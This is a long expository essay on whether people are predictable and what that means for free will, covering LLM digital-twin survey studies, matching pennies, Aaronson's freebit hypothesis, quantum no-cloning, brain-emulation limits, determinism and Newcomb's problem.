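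Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by the accuracy of the retest. The language model with both the interview and the survey answers scores 92% on this measure, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. The model closed about two thirds of the gap between the most common answer and the retest, which is a fairer measure of how well it did.

A predictor can also be more accurate than the retest. If someone undecided on a question says yes with a probability of 80% each time, their two answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a predictor that always says yes will be right 80% of the time.

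People also answered the survey questions soon after the interview, so the predictions had almost no lead time, and the model mostly had to infer what they already thought. Park and colleagues found that the interview directly contained the answer to about one question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

The simulations were much less successful at predicting what people did with real money. In five economic games, which measured traits such as generosity and trust, the model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it had both the interview and the survey answers. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulated people behaved more like calculating profit-seekers than the real ones did, and giving the model more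 information about each person didn't correct this.

Answers to new kinds of question are also hard to predict. The Twin-2K-500 dataset contains the answers of about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the accuracy of digital twins built from it as about 0.72, or 0.88 relative to people's own consistency on a retest. But when Peng, Gui and colleagues ran 19 new studies with people from the same dataset, in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins predicted their responses hardly better than a model given no information about them.

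Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of possible answers. If a twin predicts 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the person answers 5, the score is 0.83. Across 161 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a particular article, the twins scored 0.748. The same language model scored 0.734 with no personal information and 0.746 with only demographic information. Even random answers scored 0.629.

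The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. Their answers correlated with the real people's at about 0.20 on average, compared with 0.15 for demographic information alone. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The results probably differ from Park and colleagues' for more than one reason, since the two groups asked about different things and used different language models.

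*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also warns against relying on average error. It tested whether language models could fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would, and found that many of the models mostly gave answers typical of people in general. If most people score close to 3 on a five-point scale, a predictor that always predicts 3 will have a low average error but can't identify anyone unusual.

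### The advertiser objection

Aaronson considers the objection that if people were deeply unpredictable, advertisers and demagogues couldn't manipulate them so easily. Aaronson accepts that people are partly predictable, and sometimes extremely so. For example, the chief executive of General Motors almost certainly won't turn up to work naked tomorrow. But predicting this is very different from predicting every decision someone makes, the way astronomers predict a comet's path.

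Advertisers can succeed by predicting total sales, with very little ability to predict individuals. Suppose an advertisement raises the share of people who buy a product from 1% to 1.2%. If a million people see it and decide independently, the company can expect about 12,000 sales instead of 10,000, and the total will usually be within about 200 of that prediction. Yet the best guess about any one of those people is that they won't buy the product, with or without the advertisement. The company also can't tell which 2,000 or so buyers the advertisement persuaded.

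Aaronson also imagines a machine that predicts most of what people do, including what they order for dinner and which socks they pick, but regularly fails on their most important decisions. Aaronson suspects most people would feel that such a machine left their freedom basically intact. The philosopher Robert Kane has speculated that we exercise freedom only in a small number of "self-forming actions", which help to make us who we are, and otherwise run on autopilot. Aaronson concedes that if almost everyone is on autopilot almost all the time, the capacity for freedom may not be very important.

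This is a good reply to the claim that advertising shows people to be completely predictable. But the machine is imaginary, and Aaronson gives no evidence that important decisions are harder to predict than trivial ones. Someone's friends may find it easier to predict whom they will marry than which socks they will wear.

Aaronson's other piece of evidence is that investors, pundits and intelligence analysts keep failing to predict what people will do. This shows the limits of those forecasters with the information they have, but not what a machine that could scan a whole brain might predict.

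### Being unpredictable to an opponent

In matching pennies, as in rock-paper-scissors, a player needs to be unpredictable only to their opponent. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, one player, the Matcher, wins the stake from the other, the Hider; otherwise, the Hider wins it.

Suppose the Hider plays heads with probability p. If the Matcher plays heads, the Matcher wins with probability p and loses with probability 1 − p. The Matcher's average gain, in units of the stake, is therefore

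p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Suppose the Matcher's opponent in matching pennies plays heads with probability p, and each round is worth one unit. The Matcher gains 2p − 1 on average by playing heads and 1 − 2p by playing tails. One of these is positive unless p is exactly 1/2, so a Matcher who knows p can profit from any other value. The same reasoning applies to the Matcher's own choices, so each player can guarantee breaking even on average only by playing heads half the time.

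A Hider who alternates between heads and tails plays heads half the time but will soon lose every round, because the opponent can learn the pattern. The probability of heads has to be 1/2 given everything the opponent knows, including all the earlier rounds. This is Eagle's definition of randomness with the opponent as the predictor.

The Hider can do this by tossing the coin out of sight. A secure pseudorandom generator would also work, as long as the Matcher can't learn the seed.

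People who choose in their heads are at risk from an opponent who can spot patterns. If the Matcher predicts the Hider's choice correctly with probability a, and always plays the predicted side, the average gain per round is

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

At even odds, a predictor that is right 70% of the time wins on average 70 of every 100 rounds and loses 30, a net gain of 0.4 of the stake per round. At 60% accuracy, the average gain is 0.2 of the stake. Aaronson's key-press program could win a lot of money from someone who kept choosing as its users did, but on average it would break even against anyone who started choosing by coin toss.

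With different payoffs, the best strategy can be easier to predict. Suppose the Matcher wins three stakes instead of one when both coins show heads. If the Hider plays heads with probability p, the Matcher gains an average of 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 by playing heads and 1 − 2p by playing tails. The Hider does best by making these equal, which means playing heads a third of the time. The Matcher then gains an average of 1/3 of a stake per round with either choice. A Matcher who always plays tails will predict correctly two thirds of the time, but will earn no more on average than one who always plays heads and is right a third of the time. If the Hider chose each side equally often, the Matcher could play heads every time and gain an average of one stake per round.

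Loewith (2025), in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, suggests that who is better at predicting whom can also matter outside games, because it helps determine who has power in a relationship. People have generally predicted their domesticated animals and tools better than the reverse, and Loewith thinks AI may be the first exception. Choosing at random is often a poor defence against being predicted in such relationships, because people care about what they choose as well as about hiding it. A house buyer who picked an offer at random would be harder for the seller to predict, but would sometimes pay more than the house was worth to them.

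## Prediction by any physically possible technology

In 2008, a scanner predicted button presses with 60% accuracy, but a later machine might reach 99%. Aaronson therefore proposes that the predictor be any technology the laws of physics allow, provided that it doesn't destroy the system it is predicting. This standard doesn't change as machines improve.

If the predictor can use any physically possible technology, whether people count as predictable doesn't change each time an engineer improves a scanner. This standard also excludes demons with magical knowledge, which could predict even a quantum device's next million random bits. We can always imagine a demon that has read a list of those bits in a book hidden outside the universe. Aaronson similarly complains that determinism becomes an empty claim if the state of the world may include a hidden record of everything that will happen.

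A physically possible machine has to get its information by measuring something, so whether it could predict a person depends on physics and neuroscience. Experiments can help answer the question.

### The definition

In an appendix on defining freedom, Aaronson makes the idea precise. A predictor P observes a system S for a while and then has to forecast its behaviour. Someone must first specify four things:

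- The *allowed interventions* are the things P may do to S. Shooting people makes them very easy to predict, so the list has to exclude that. But it can't exclude every disturbance, because even an interview changes a person slightly.
- The *screenable inputs* are outside influences that P may monitor, such as what a person sees and hears. P doesn't have to foresee a phone call from a stranger, only how the person would react to it.
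- The *observable behaviours* are what P has to forecast. For a person, these might be words and movements, but not the path of every molecule they breathe out.
- The *reference class*, C, contains all the systems that P must be able to handle.

Without a reference class, every system would be predictable. For any one person, there is a possible machine that has the right forecasts built in, just as for any seed there is a fast program with that seed written into it. P has to work for every system in C, so it must use observations to identify which one it is predicting.

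P observes S for a time t, using only the allowed interventions. It then gives a probability distribution over S's later behaviour, which may depend on the inputs S receives. P is a *(t, ε, δ)-predictor* for C if, for every S in C, its distribution is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If someone's probability of accepting a job is 0.72 and P predicts 0.70, the distance is 0.02.

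C is *mechanistic* if predictors can get as close to the true probabilities as anyone likes:

for all ε, δ > 0, there is a time t and a (t, ε, δ)-predictor for C.

Otherwise, C is *free*. For a free class there is some level of accuracy that no predictor can reach, however long it observes.

### A computer and a radioactive atom

Digital computers are mechanistic. A predictor can read a computer's memory and disks without damaging it, monitor everything that arrives at its input ports, and run the same program on another machine.

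Radioactive atoms are mechanistic too, although nobody can predict when a particular one will decay. Carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years, so the probability that an atom of it survives for another T years is

2^(−T/5,700).

A carbon-14 atom has about a 1.2% chance of decaying within a century. According to standard quantum mechanics, no further information would improve this prediction, so a predictor who gives these odds has the true distribution. A computer that takes random bits from a quantum device is also mechanistic, because a predictor can give the true distribution of its outputs.

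Under Eagle's definition, the time of the atom's decay is random for everyone, because no observation improves on the long-run odds. But the odds themselves are easy to predict, so an unpredictable event can come from a system, like the atom, that is not free in Aaronson's sense.

### Choices that remain in the definition

The definition specifies what the predictor can do but not which interventions on the person are allowed. Suppose surgeons could replace a person's neurons with microchips, one at a time. P would then have to predict only a digital machine. Someone who thinks the person survives this operation might allow it, while someone who thinks it replaces the person with something else would not. They could agree about all of physics and still disagree about whether people are mechanistic. Aaronson assumes a set of allowed interventions rather than trying to derive it.

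Whether a system counts as predictable also depends on which observable behaviours are to be predicted. A very simple predictor can forecast whether an executive will wear clothes to work, but perhaps nothing can forecast everything the same person will say over the next ten years.

Aaronson acknowledges that the definition puts no limit on t, so a class counts as mechanistic even if the predictor has to observe for 10^100 years before it can forecast anything, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years. We could require t to be shorter than a human life, but then whether a class counts as mechanistic would depend on how long people live.

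Conversely, the requirement of arbitrary accuracy can make people count as free when most of us would call them extremely predictable. Suppose the best physically possible predictor could get within 0.01 of the true probabilities for everything a person might do, but never within 0.001. It would fail the requirement, so people would be free by this definition.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

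A predictor only has to give the right odds, so a system can be free only if no physically possible predictor can learn the odds, or if the odds don't exist. *Knightian uncertainty* is uncertainty that cannot be reliably expressed as probabilities. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

The bets someone will accept are one way to describe such uncertainty. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a certain country has a monarch in 2090. Someone might buy it for up to 20p, sell it for 60p or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. They treat the probability as a range from 0.2 to 0.6 rather than a single number. Aaronson likewise represents Knightian uncertainty with a set of probability distributions.

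A person who had to bet would pick a number, but that doesn't make the number calibrated, and P needs the right odds. So the bet doesn't show that the uncertainty is ordinary probability, although many statisticians would argue that it does.

If P gives each unknown bit a probability of 1/2, small errors on individual bits can add up to a large error on the whole sequence. Suppose 1,000 independent bits each have a probability of 0.55 of being 1. P's probability for each bit is off by only 0.05, but P predicts about 500 ones when there will be about 550, and the distance between its distribution for the whole sequence and the true one is about 0.89. P could have learned the 0.55 from many earlier bits produced by the same source, so the problem arises when there is no relevant record to learn from.

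### States that cannot be copied

Quantum mechanics puts a limit on what a predictor can learn about a single particle. A *qubit* is a quantum system with two basic states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, and it can also be in a combination of them,

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩.

Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Someone who knew a and b could give the right odds. But the measurement produces only a single 0 or 1 and destroys the original combination.

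A predictor could get around this if it could copy the qubit a million times and measure the copies. The *no-cloning theorem* proves that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine turns |0⟩ into two copies, |00⟩, and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine must treat a combination by acting on each part separately. Given (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, it therefore produces

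(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

Two real copies would be in the state (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2. If we measured them, the results would differ half the time. The results from the machine's output always match, so the machine has failed to copy the state.

A quantum state can be lost in this way with nobody present. Science News' *Finding a quantum way to make free will possible* explains that interaction with any matter has the same effect as a measurement.

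A predictor P may know a system's state without measuring it, so the no-cloning theorem doesn't by itself make the system free. If P watched a technician set up the laser that produced a photon, P can work out the photon's state from the settings. The theorem limits P only when P could not have observed how the state was produced.

### Freebits

A *freebit* is a qubit for which even the most complete physical description leaves Knightian uncertainty. Aaronson hypothesizes that some qubits are freebits, left over from the beginning of the universe. When a laser emits a photon, the laser's settings are what Aaronson calls a past macroscopic determinant, a large-scale fact in the photon's history from which a predictor could have worked out the photon's state. A freebit would have no such fact anywhere in its history, back to the Big Bang.

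Candidates include photons of the cosmic microwave background, many of which have travelled undisturbed since the universe was about 380,000 years old. Aaronson credits the older, general idea of looking for freedom in the universe's starting conditions rather than its laws to Carl Hoefer, Cristi Stoica and Alan Turing.

The freebit hypothesis requires only that some of the original qubits were in states that no law or record reveals, and that these states affect what people do billions of years later. It doesn't require the early universe to have contained a coded list of everyone's choices. Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Reframing the Free Will Debate* that it couldn't have contained one, because a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information.

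For a brain to escape every physically possible predictor in this way, several things must be true:

- Freebits exist, and some of them reach the brain without leaving a readable trace on the way.
- The brain amplifies them enough to change the probabilities of what the person does.
- No allowed intervention can read them first, or make them irrelevant.

The first condition faces a serious difficulty. The microwave background very closely matches the radiation of an object at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so a predictor who knows this can calculate odds for what its photons will do. A defender of freebits has to claim that these odds, which hold for all the photons physicists have measured, might be wrong for the few that affect someone's decisions.

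The second condition could also turn out to be false. The voltages in a computer chip jitter, but its circuits treat every voltage in one range as 0 and every voltage in another as 1, so a predictor can ignore the jitter. Aaronson calls this a "clean digital abstraction layer" and accepts that if neuroscientists found one in the brain, it would seriously weaken the hypothesis. P would then need to read only the digital layer.

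### The weather and the gerbil

The weather also amplifies tiny disturbances, so if such amplification is enough to make a brain free, it seems a thunderstorm must be free too.

Aaronson replies that the weather is probably unpredictable in the ordinary way, meaning that its outcomes can still be given probabilities. If scientists had measured the atmosphere as precisely as quantum mechanics permits, a supercomputer might give a 23% probability of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. Adding a butterfly could change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the probability, which already averages over the effects of countless other small disturbances.

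Brains may be different, on this account, because a neuron fires only when its input passes a threshold. Most molecular changes would do nothing, but a few would push an important neuron just past its threshold. The effects can also last, since one bad decision can change the rest of someone's life, whereas a butterfly won't change how often Shanghai has storms.

Whether this reply works depends on how much other noise there is. Suppose a decision follows the majority of 101 random events inside the brain, each equally likely to favour yes or no, and a freebit controls one of them. The freebit matters only when the other 100 events are tied, so it changes the probability of a yes by about 8 percentage points. With 10,001 events, the change is only 0.8 points, and with a million it is less than 0.1. If decisions depend on that many events, a single freebit has no more influence than the butterfly.

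Aaronson's gerbil objection starts with a mechanistic computer program that behaves as intelligently as a person. The program then begins getting its random numbers from the movements of a gerbil in a box. If the gerbil is free in the technical sense, so is the combined system. But it seems absurd that the gerbil could give the program anything worth calling freedom.

The reply is that we can separate the gerbil from the program. Replacing the gerbil with an ordinary random number generator would not change the program's intelligence or character, whereas a brain may have no such boundary between thinking and noise. This is a reasonable answer, but it adds a requirement to the definition, which by itself makes the computer with a gerbil as free as the gerbil.

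### A predictor for every computable pattern

Another objection is that Knightian uncertainty could not survive a long enough record. Suppose P sees a sequence of someone's yes-or-no decisions and has to give odds for the next one. P can use the *universal prior*, from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which covers every program that could generate such a sequence, including programs that use random bits. Each program starts with a weight proportional to 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, and P updates the weights after each decision.

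Suppose the decisions really come from a program Q. The universal prior gave Q a weight of at least 2^(−length of Q) from the start, so

total penalty of the universal prior ≤ total penalty of Q + length of Q,

with penalties in bits. Over an endless sequence, the extra penalty per decision shrinks to nothing. It would follow that a person's decisions are either learnable or random with learnable odds, and that there is no room for a third possibility.

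One answer, which Aaronson considers, is that some sequences don't come from any program. Legg's construction, applied to the universal prior, gives a sequence that the prior predicts badly forever. But this answer helps only someone willing to claim that human decisions are uncomputable.

The guarantee is also of very little use over a human lifetime. The human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses. If Q needed one bit for each, it would be 10^14 bits long. Someone who made a yes-or-no decision every second for 80 years would make about 2.5 × 10^9 of them. A predictor that always answered 1/2 would have a total penalty of 2.5 × 10^9 bits, so a guarantee of doing at most 10^14 bits worse than Q is no help. A much shorter program might predict the person well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

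The universal prior also isn't a physically possible predictor, because no program can compute it exactly. Its weights depend on the programming language, and two languages can give very different odds until the record is long. The objection therefore doesn't prove that people are mechanistic. But this doesn't prove that they are free, since some other predictor might succeed by scanning the brain.

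### Do brains amplify microscopic events?

Neurons signal by letting charged atoms through tiny pores in their membranes, called ion channels, which open and close at random. Suppose each of N channels is open half the time, independently of the others. The number open at any moment is about N/2, give or take √N/2, which is a relative variation of 1/√N. This is 0.1% for a million channels and 10% for 100.

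The noise matters most in the smallest parts of a neuron. The review *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) describes how the noise makes a neuron's voltage jitter even when no signals are arriving, which affects how easily the neuron fires. Noise can also be useful, because it can lift a signal that would otherwise be too weak to detect.

*Noise-Induced Transitions and Coherence Resonance in a 5D Conductance-Based Neuronal Model* (2026) estimates from simulations that noise is strong enough to disrupt the model neuron's slow rhythm in a region with fewer than about 100 working ion channels. A neuron's thin outer branches, and the individual spines on them, can have that few. According to the paper, its equations, which treat the number of open channels as a continuous quantity, become less accurate at this scale.

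Jitter in a spine need not change a decision. Potter and colleagues find little evidence that single quantum events can generally determine whether a neuron fires, and no evidence that decisions in mammals are generally sensitive to whether one neuron fires once. Neural systems often seem to be built so that such details don't affect the outcome. This counts against the idea that one freebit could change a person's decision by changing whether one neuron fires.

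Potter and colleagues nevertheless believe that the brain's future is open. A large molecule in a cell undergoes about 10^14 collisions per second, and in their view each collision is slightly indefinite because no particle has an exact position and momentum. They describe the brain as chaotic, so the combined indefiniteness of these collisions leaves many possible futures, and no single quantum event has to be decisive.

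Suppose they are right, and that the indefiniteness is resolved "apparently genuinely at random", as they also write. If the resolution follows the probabilities of quantum mechanics, the brain is in the same position as the carbon-14 atom. Determinism is false and nobody can say for certain what the person will do, but a physically possible predictor might still give the right odds. The ion-channel model likewise treats the noise as a random process with a known strength. Evidence that brains amplify noise therefore counts against exact prediction but doesn't yet support Knightian freedom.

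### What a scan would have to capture

To give the right odds for a particular person, a predictor needs to know the rules by which neurons compute and change, and the state of that person's brain, such as which neurons connect and how strongly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls finding out the rules "functionalization" and reading the state "scanning". In Aaronson's terms, P could learn the rules from other members of the reference class, but would have to scan S itself.

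Existing methods fall far short of what P would need. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that no method had yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers could record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex with calcium imaging, but this doesn't pick out single spikes. Voltage imaging does, but it had reached only tens of thousands of neurons.

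Mapping the connections is further along, and researchers have made several complete maps of adult fruit-fly brains. But they have to kill the animal, fix the brain chemically and cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick. Aaronson's definition would presumably rule out this method. These are limits of 2025 technology, though, and don't prove that a gentler scan is physically impossible.

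The more basic question is how much detail P needs. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, glial cells, the rules by which synapses change and even the diffusion of signalling molecules among the things that might matter, and say that which of them do is "a strictly empirical question". People who preserve brains in the hope of later revival face the same uncertainty. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) describes a proposal to slice a preserved brain and scan it with electron microscopes. Critics attacked the proposal because the scan would contain no molecular information. Since nobody can settle how much detail is necessary, most people in the field want to preserve as much molecular structure as possible.

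Whether quantum mechanics limits P's predictions depends on how much detail about the brain P needs. If connections, synaptic strengths and types of molecule are enough, the no-cloning theorem is no obstacle, because these are stable, large-scale facts that a machine could in principle read and copy. If the odds of a decision depend on the exact quantum state of particular molecules, P may be unable to learn that state without changing it.

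P may not be able to learn even the large-scale facts by observation alone. Zanichelli and colleagues note that recordings of normal activity often fit several models, and that researchers need to stimulate or silence neurons to find out which is right. How much P can learn therefore depends partly on which of these interventions the definition allows.

They also separate two kinds of model. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs, while an *emulation* also reproduces the processes that cause them. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. P doesn't strictly need an emulation, since only the forecasts count under Aaronson's definition. But those forecasts have to hold for unfamiliar inputs, where any black-box predictor is weakest.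 Someone with an accurate emulation could run it thousands of times with different random noise and count how often it made each choice.

### Does free will need unpredictability?

Aaronson holds that this strong kind of unpredictability is necessary for free will but not sufficient. The gerbil example shows why it isn't sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is more controversial.

*Compatibilists* believe that people could have free will even if determinism were true. Aaronson distinguishes weak compatibilists, who believe this as long as nobody could use the deterministic laws to predict people, from strong ones, who would believe it even if a working prediction machine existed. Only the strong view conflicts with the claim that free will requires unpredictability.

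The best argument against strong compatibilism comes from imagining life with the machine. Suppose Ruth's employer owns one that has scanned her brain. The employer can find out what salary she would accept before making an offer. If she would refuse, the employer can test other pitches on the machine until one works. Ruth still thinks the offer over, but the employer doesn't have to wait to learn her answer, and predictions sealed in envelopes beforehand could demonstrate the machine's accuracy. Many people would feel that their choices had lost something important, an effect that deterministic laws don't have when nobody can exploit them.

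A strong compatibilist can reply that Ruth has lost privacy and bargaining power, not free will. The machine gets her answer right because it reproduces her reasons. If she had cared less about money, it would have predicted something else. Her thinking still causes her decision, even if a machine has already worked through the same steps.

Being predictable is often a sign that someone's choices are their own. If Ruth finds a wallet and her friends are certain she will return it, they are giving her credit for her character. She may want to be predictable, so they can rely on her promises.

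Potter and colleagues quote a more general point from the philosopher John Martin Fischer, who thinks that our view of ourselves as free and responsible should be "resilient" to discoveries in physics. When we decide whether to blame someone, we ask whether they knew what they were doing and could respond to reasons, not where the photons in their brain came from. Suppose a surgeon could replace all the freebits in Ruth's brain with ordinary quantum randomness without changing how she thinks. Neither she nor anyone else would notice, so it would be strange if she had lost her free will.

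This case resembles the gerbil objection, to which Aaronson replied that replacing the gerbil would make no difference to the program. To reject the comparison, Aaronson has to claim that no such replacement is possible in a brain because the freebits and the thinking are too intertwined to separate, and there is no evidence yet for that claim.

Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* raises a weaker objection with its proposed "Toddler Test". Toddlers answer no to every question, which makes their answers completely predictable, yet they play this game precisely to exercise their will. But Aaronson doesn't claim that every free choice is hard to predict. To count as mechanistic, a toddler would have to be predictable in everything, and the same article points out that nobody knows when the toddler will stop playing.

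Potter and colleagues reject determinism, so they don't need compatibilism. But they also doubt that openness is the hard part of free will. If many futures are physically possible at every moment, having alternatives is easy, but we still need to explain how a person brings about the one they want. That explanation would describe how Ruth's reasons control what she does. The better her reasons control her actions, the easier she may be to predict for someone who knows those reasons.

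## An ideal simulator outside the world

Someone who doubts that any machine could scan Ruth's brain can still say that a being with complete information could predict her. This being is the ideal simulator, like the intelligence Laplace imagined. It stands outside the world, so it needs no instruments and disturbs nothing. The claim that it could predict Ruth may reflect only the speaker's assumptions about the laws of nature, rather than anything about Ruth.

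### An encyclopedia that only God can read

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, is a simple deterministic world made up of a grid of cells that are either on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on next, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. Saying that an ideal simulator could predict the grid only restates that the grid follows a deterministic rule.

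The same is true of the real world if it is deterministic. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) assume that determinism implies predictability for a God-like observer outside the universe who knows its state and laws. That observer could predict Ruth, but it could also predict every raindrop, so its success wouldn't show that she is simple, unthinking or easy to manipulate.

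Aaronson argues that no observation could refute some claims of determinism. A religious person might believe that all events are predetermined by an encyclopedia that only God can read. A secular person might define "the present state of the universe" as containing whatever is needed to determine the future. If physicists find an event that the known facts don't determine, this person adds a hidden fact that does. Determinism in this sense would be true of any logically possible universe, and Aaronson thinks it is too weak to threaten free will.

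The determinist can reply that when we fail to predict something, this is "our problem, not Nature's". That is correct, since a Life grid would be just as deterministic if nobody had worked out its rule. But it doesn't answer the objection, because the determinist still hasn't said what an indeterministic world would be like.

A better reply is to require laws. Suppose one cell in a Life grid is faulty and turns on and off for no reason. After a thousand ticks, someone can list the cell's state at each tick, and that list is a function from ticks to states. Rummens and Cuypers note that a function of this kind exists even in an indeterministic universe, which is why they define determinism as requiring a "law-like" function. They don't say exactly what makes a function law-like, but one short rule covers every cell of a normal grid, while the faulty cell needs a separate entry for each tick.

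Determinism can be tested if further conditions are added to it. One such version says that particles carry instructions that fix the result of every measurement, and that nothing done to one particle affects a distant one. Aaronson describes a game that tests this version. Alice and Bob are far apart, and each receives a random bit and answers with a bit. To win, they must give different answers if both received a 1, and the same answer otherwise. They can win at most 75% of the time with shared instructions, for example by always answering 0, but about 85% of the time with entangled particles. Experiments since the 1980s have confirmed the quantum effect behind this.

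The results rule out local instructions, unless something matched the particles to the measurements in advance. They don't rule out Bohmian mechanics, because in that theory what happens in one place can affect particles far away. They also don't rule out the bare claim that something fixed each result, but only because that claim makes no predictions.

### When the laws leave the future open

If some events have no sufficient cause, an ideal simulator that knows only the present state and the laws can't be certain of the future, but it can calculate probabilities. Suppose quantum events in Ruth's brain give her a 70% chance of accepting a job. The simulator's best forecast is 70%, and if it has to name one outcome, "accept" will be right 70% of the time. A perfect duplicate of Ruth would match her decision only 58% of the time, just as a survey retest can be less accurate than a good predictor.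 If her decision depended on freebits, even the simulator might be unable to assign it a probability.

### Prediction or a second occurrence

In a deterministic world, a perfect duplicate in the same situation does exactly what Ruth does. Aaronson sees no way to distinguish a perfect predictor of a person from a second copy of that person by behavior. If two entities respond to every situation as Ruth would, it is unclear why only one of them is Ruth and the other is a model.

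A simulator that runs a duplicate has the answer before Ruth decides, which is all that an employer with a prediction machine would want. It therefore seems fair to call this a prediction, although Eagle excludes a similar trick, replaying a recorded run, as cheating. If copying every step of her thinking produces the same thinking, the run also seems to be an earlier occurrence of the decision itself.

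Other perfect predictions don't repeat the process. Someone who knows the shortcut for rule 90 can work out where the two black cells in row 1,024 are without computing the rows in between. So whether the ideal simulator has to duplicate Ruth depends on whether there is a shortcut for what it is predicting about her.

Copying people also raises questions for them that an outside simulation doesn't answer. Aaronson adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. While Ruth is under anaesthetic in a white room, an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she wakes up there as the only Ruth. If it lands heads, a thousand Ruths wake up in a thousand identical white rooms. When she wakes up, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

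Some people say 1/2, because the coin is fair. Others say 1000/1001, because a thousand of the 1,001 possible awakenings follow heads. In a second version, 999 of the thousand rooms are blue, and Ruth wakes up in a white one. This was certain after tails but had only a one in a thousand chance after heads, so both groups have to lower their estimates:

| How Ruth reasons | Probability of heads, all rooms white | Probability of heads, 999 rooms blue |
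|---|---|---|
| The number of copies makes no difference | 1/2 | 1/1001 |
| Each possible awakening counts equally | 1000/1001 | 1/2 |

Many people want to answer 1/2 both times, but neither way of reasoning allows it. The simulator knows how the coin landed and how every Ruth will bet. Suppose it tells her only that if her brain makes her expect heads, she will expect heads. Aaronson calls this kind of answer a "worthless tautology" because she wanted to know what she *should* expect, and a perfect prediction of her reasoning doesn't replace that reasoning.

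### Newcomb's problem

The idea that a predictor contains a copy of the person also appears in a well-known puzzle about choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick helped to popularise. A Predictor offers Ruth two closed boxes, and she can take only the first or both. The second box always contains $1,000. The first contains $1,000,000 if the Predictor predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The Predictor has played hundreds of times and has never been wrong.

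The case for taking both boxes is that the money is already in the first box or it isn't, and either way she gets $1,000 more. The case for taking only the first is that people who do leave with a million dollars, and people who take both leave with a thousand.

The Predictor doesn't have to be perfect for the puzzle to arise. If it is right with probability a, whatever the player chooses, the average winnings are

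one box: 1,000,000a

both boxes: 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000.

One-boxers do better on average if a is greater than 0.5005. At 90% accuracy they average $900,000, against $101,000 for people who take both.

Aaronson favours taking one box, but wants to explain how this can be rational when Ruth's choice can't change the past. He notes that she could base her decision on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters. He therefore calls predicting her choice "you-complete", and concludes that a reliable Predictor must contain a simulation of her detailed enough to be another copy. As Ruth thinks about the boxes, she can't tell whether she is the original or the copy. If she is the copy, her decision determines, by ordinary causation, whether the Predictor fills the box.

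### How much does the Predictor need to know?

The term "you-complete" comes from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if being able to solve every case of it would be enough to solve every other problem in the class. By analogy, a Predictor that was right *whatever* rule Ruth used to choose would have to be able to answer almost any question about her.

But the Predictor only has to be right about the rule she actually uses. If she has published an article in favour of taking one box, someone who has read it can probably predict her choice without having a copy of her. If she decides by her friend's name, the Predictor needs to know only that rule and the name. Even a perfect record doesn't show that the Predictor is infallible, since a predictor that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 74% chance of getting 300 choices in a row right.

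Aaronson's argument is more convincing for a Predictor that has to succeed with everyone, including people who base their choice on a memory they have never mentioned. The Predictor can't know in advance which memory will matter, so it may need a scan that captures nearly all of a person's memories. Even then, it might find a shortcut from the memory to the choice without running a copy of the person.

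The defence of taking one box therefore fails if the Predictor has only read Ruth's article, because there is then no simulated Ruth that she could be. She might still have another good reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

### Dennett's Martians

People often predict each other with far less information than a copy would contain. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls one way of doing this the *intentional stance*. The predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. This may not reveal the exact words of a politician's speech, but it can give good reason to expect the politician to support the unions. In chess, it typically narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones.

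The *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. Dennett holds that having beliefs is simply being reliably predictable, in many different ways, from the intentional stance. Nozick objected by imagining Martians who understand us as easily as engineers understand thermostats. By tracking every particle on Wall Street, they can predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to think about beliefs. This raises the question of whether we have beliefs only from the point of view of predictors as limited as ourselves.

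Dennett replies that the Martians could be missing something objective. Suppose they predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as the broker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The broker could have moved in countless other ways, or someone else could have placed the order, with almost the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have predicted the order without understanding which of its features mattered.

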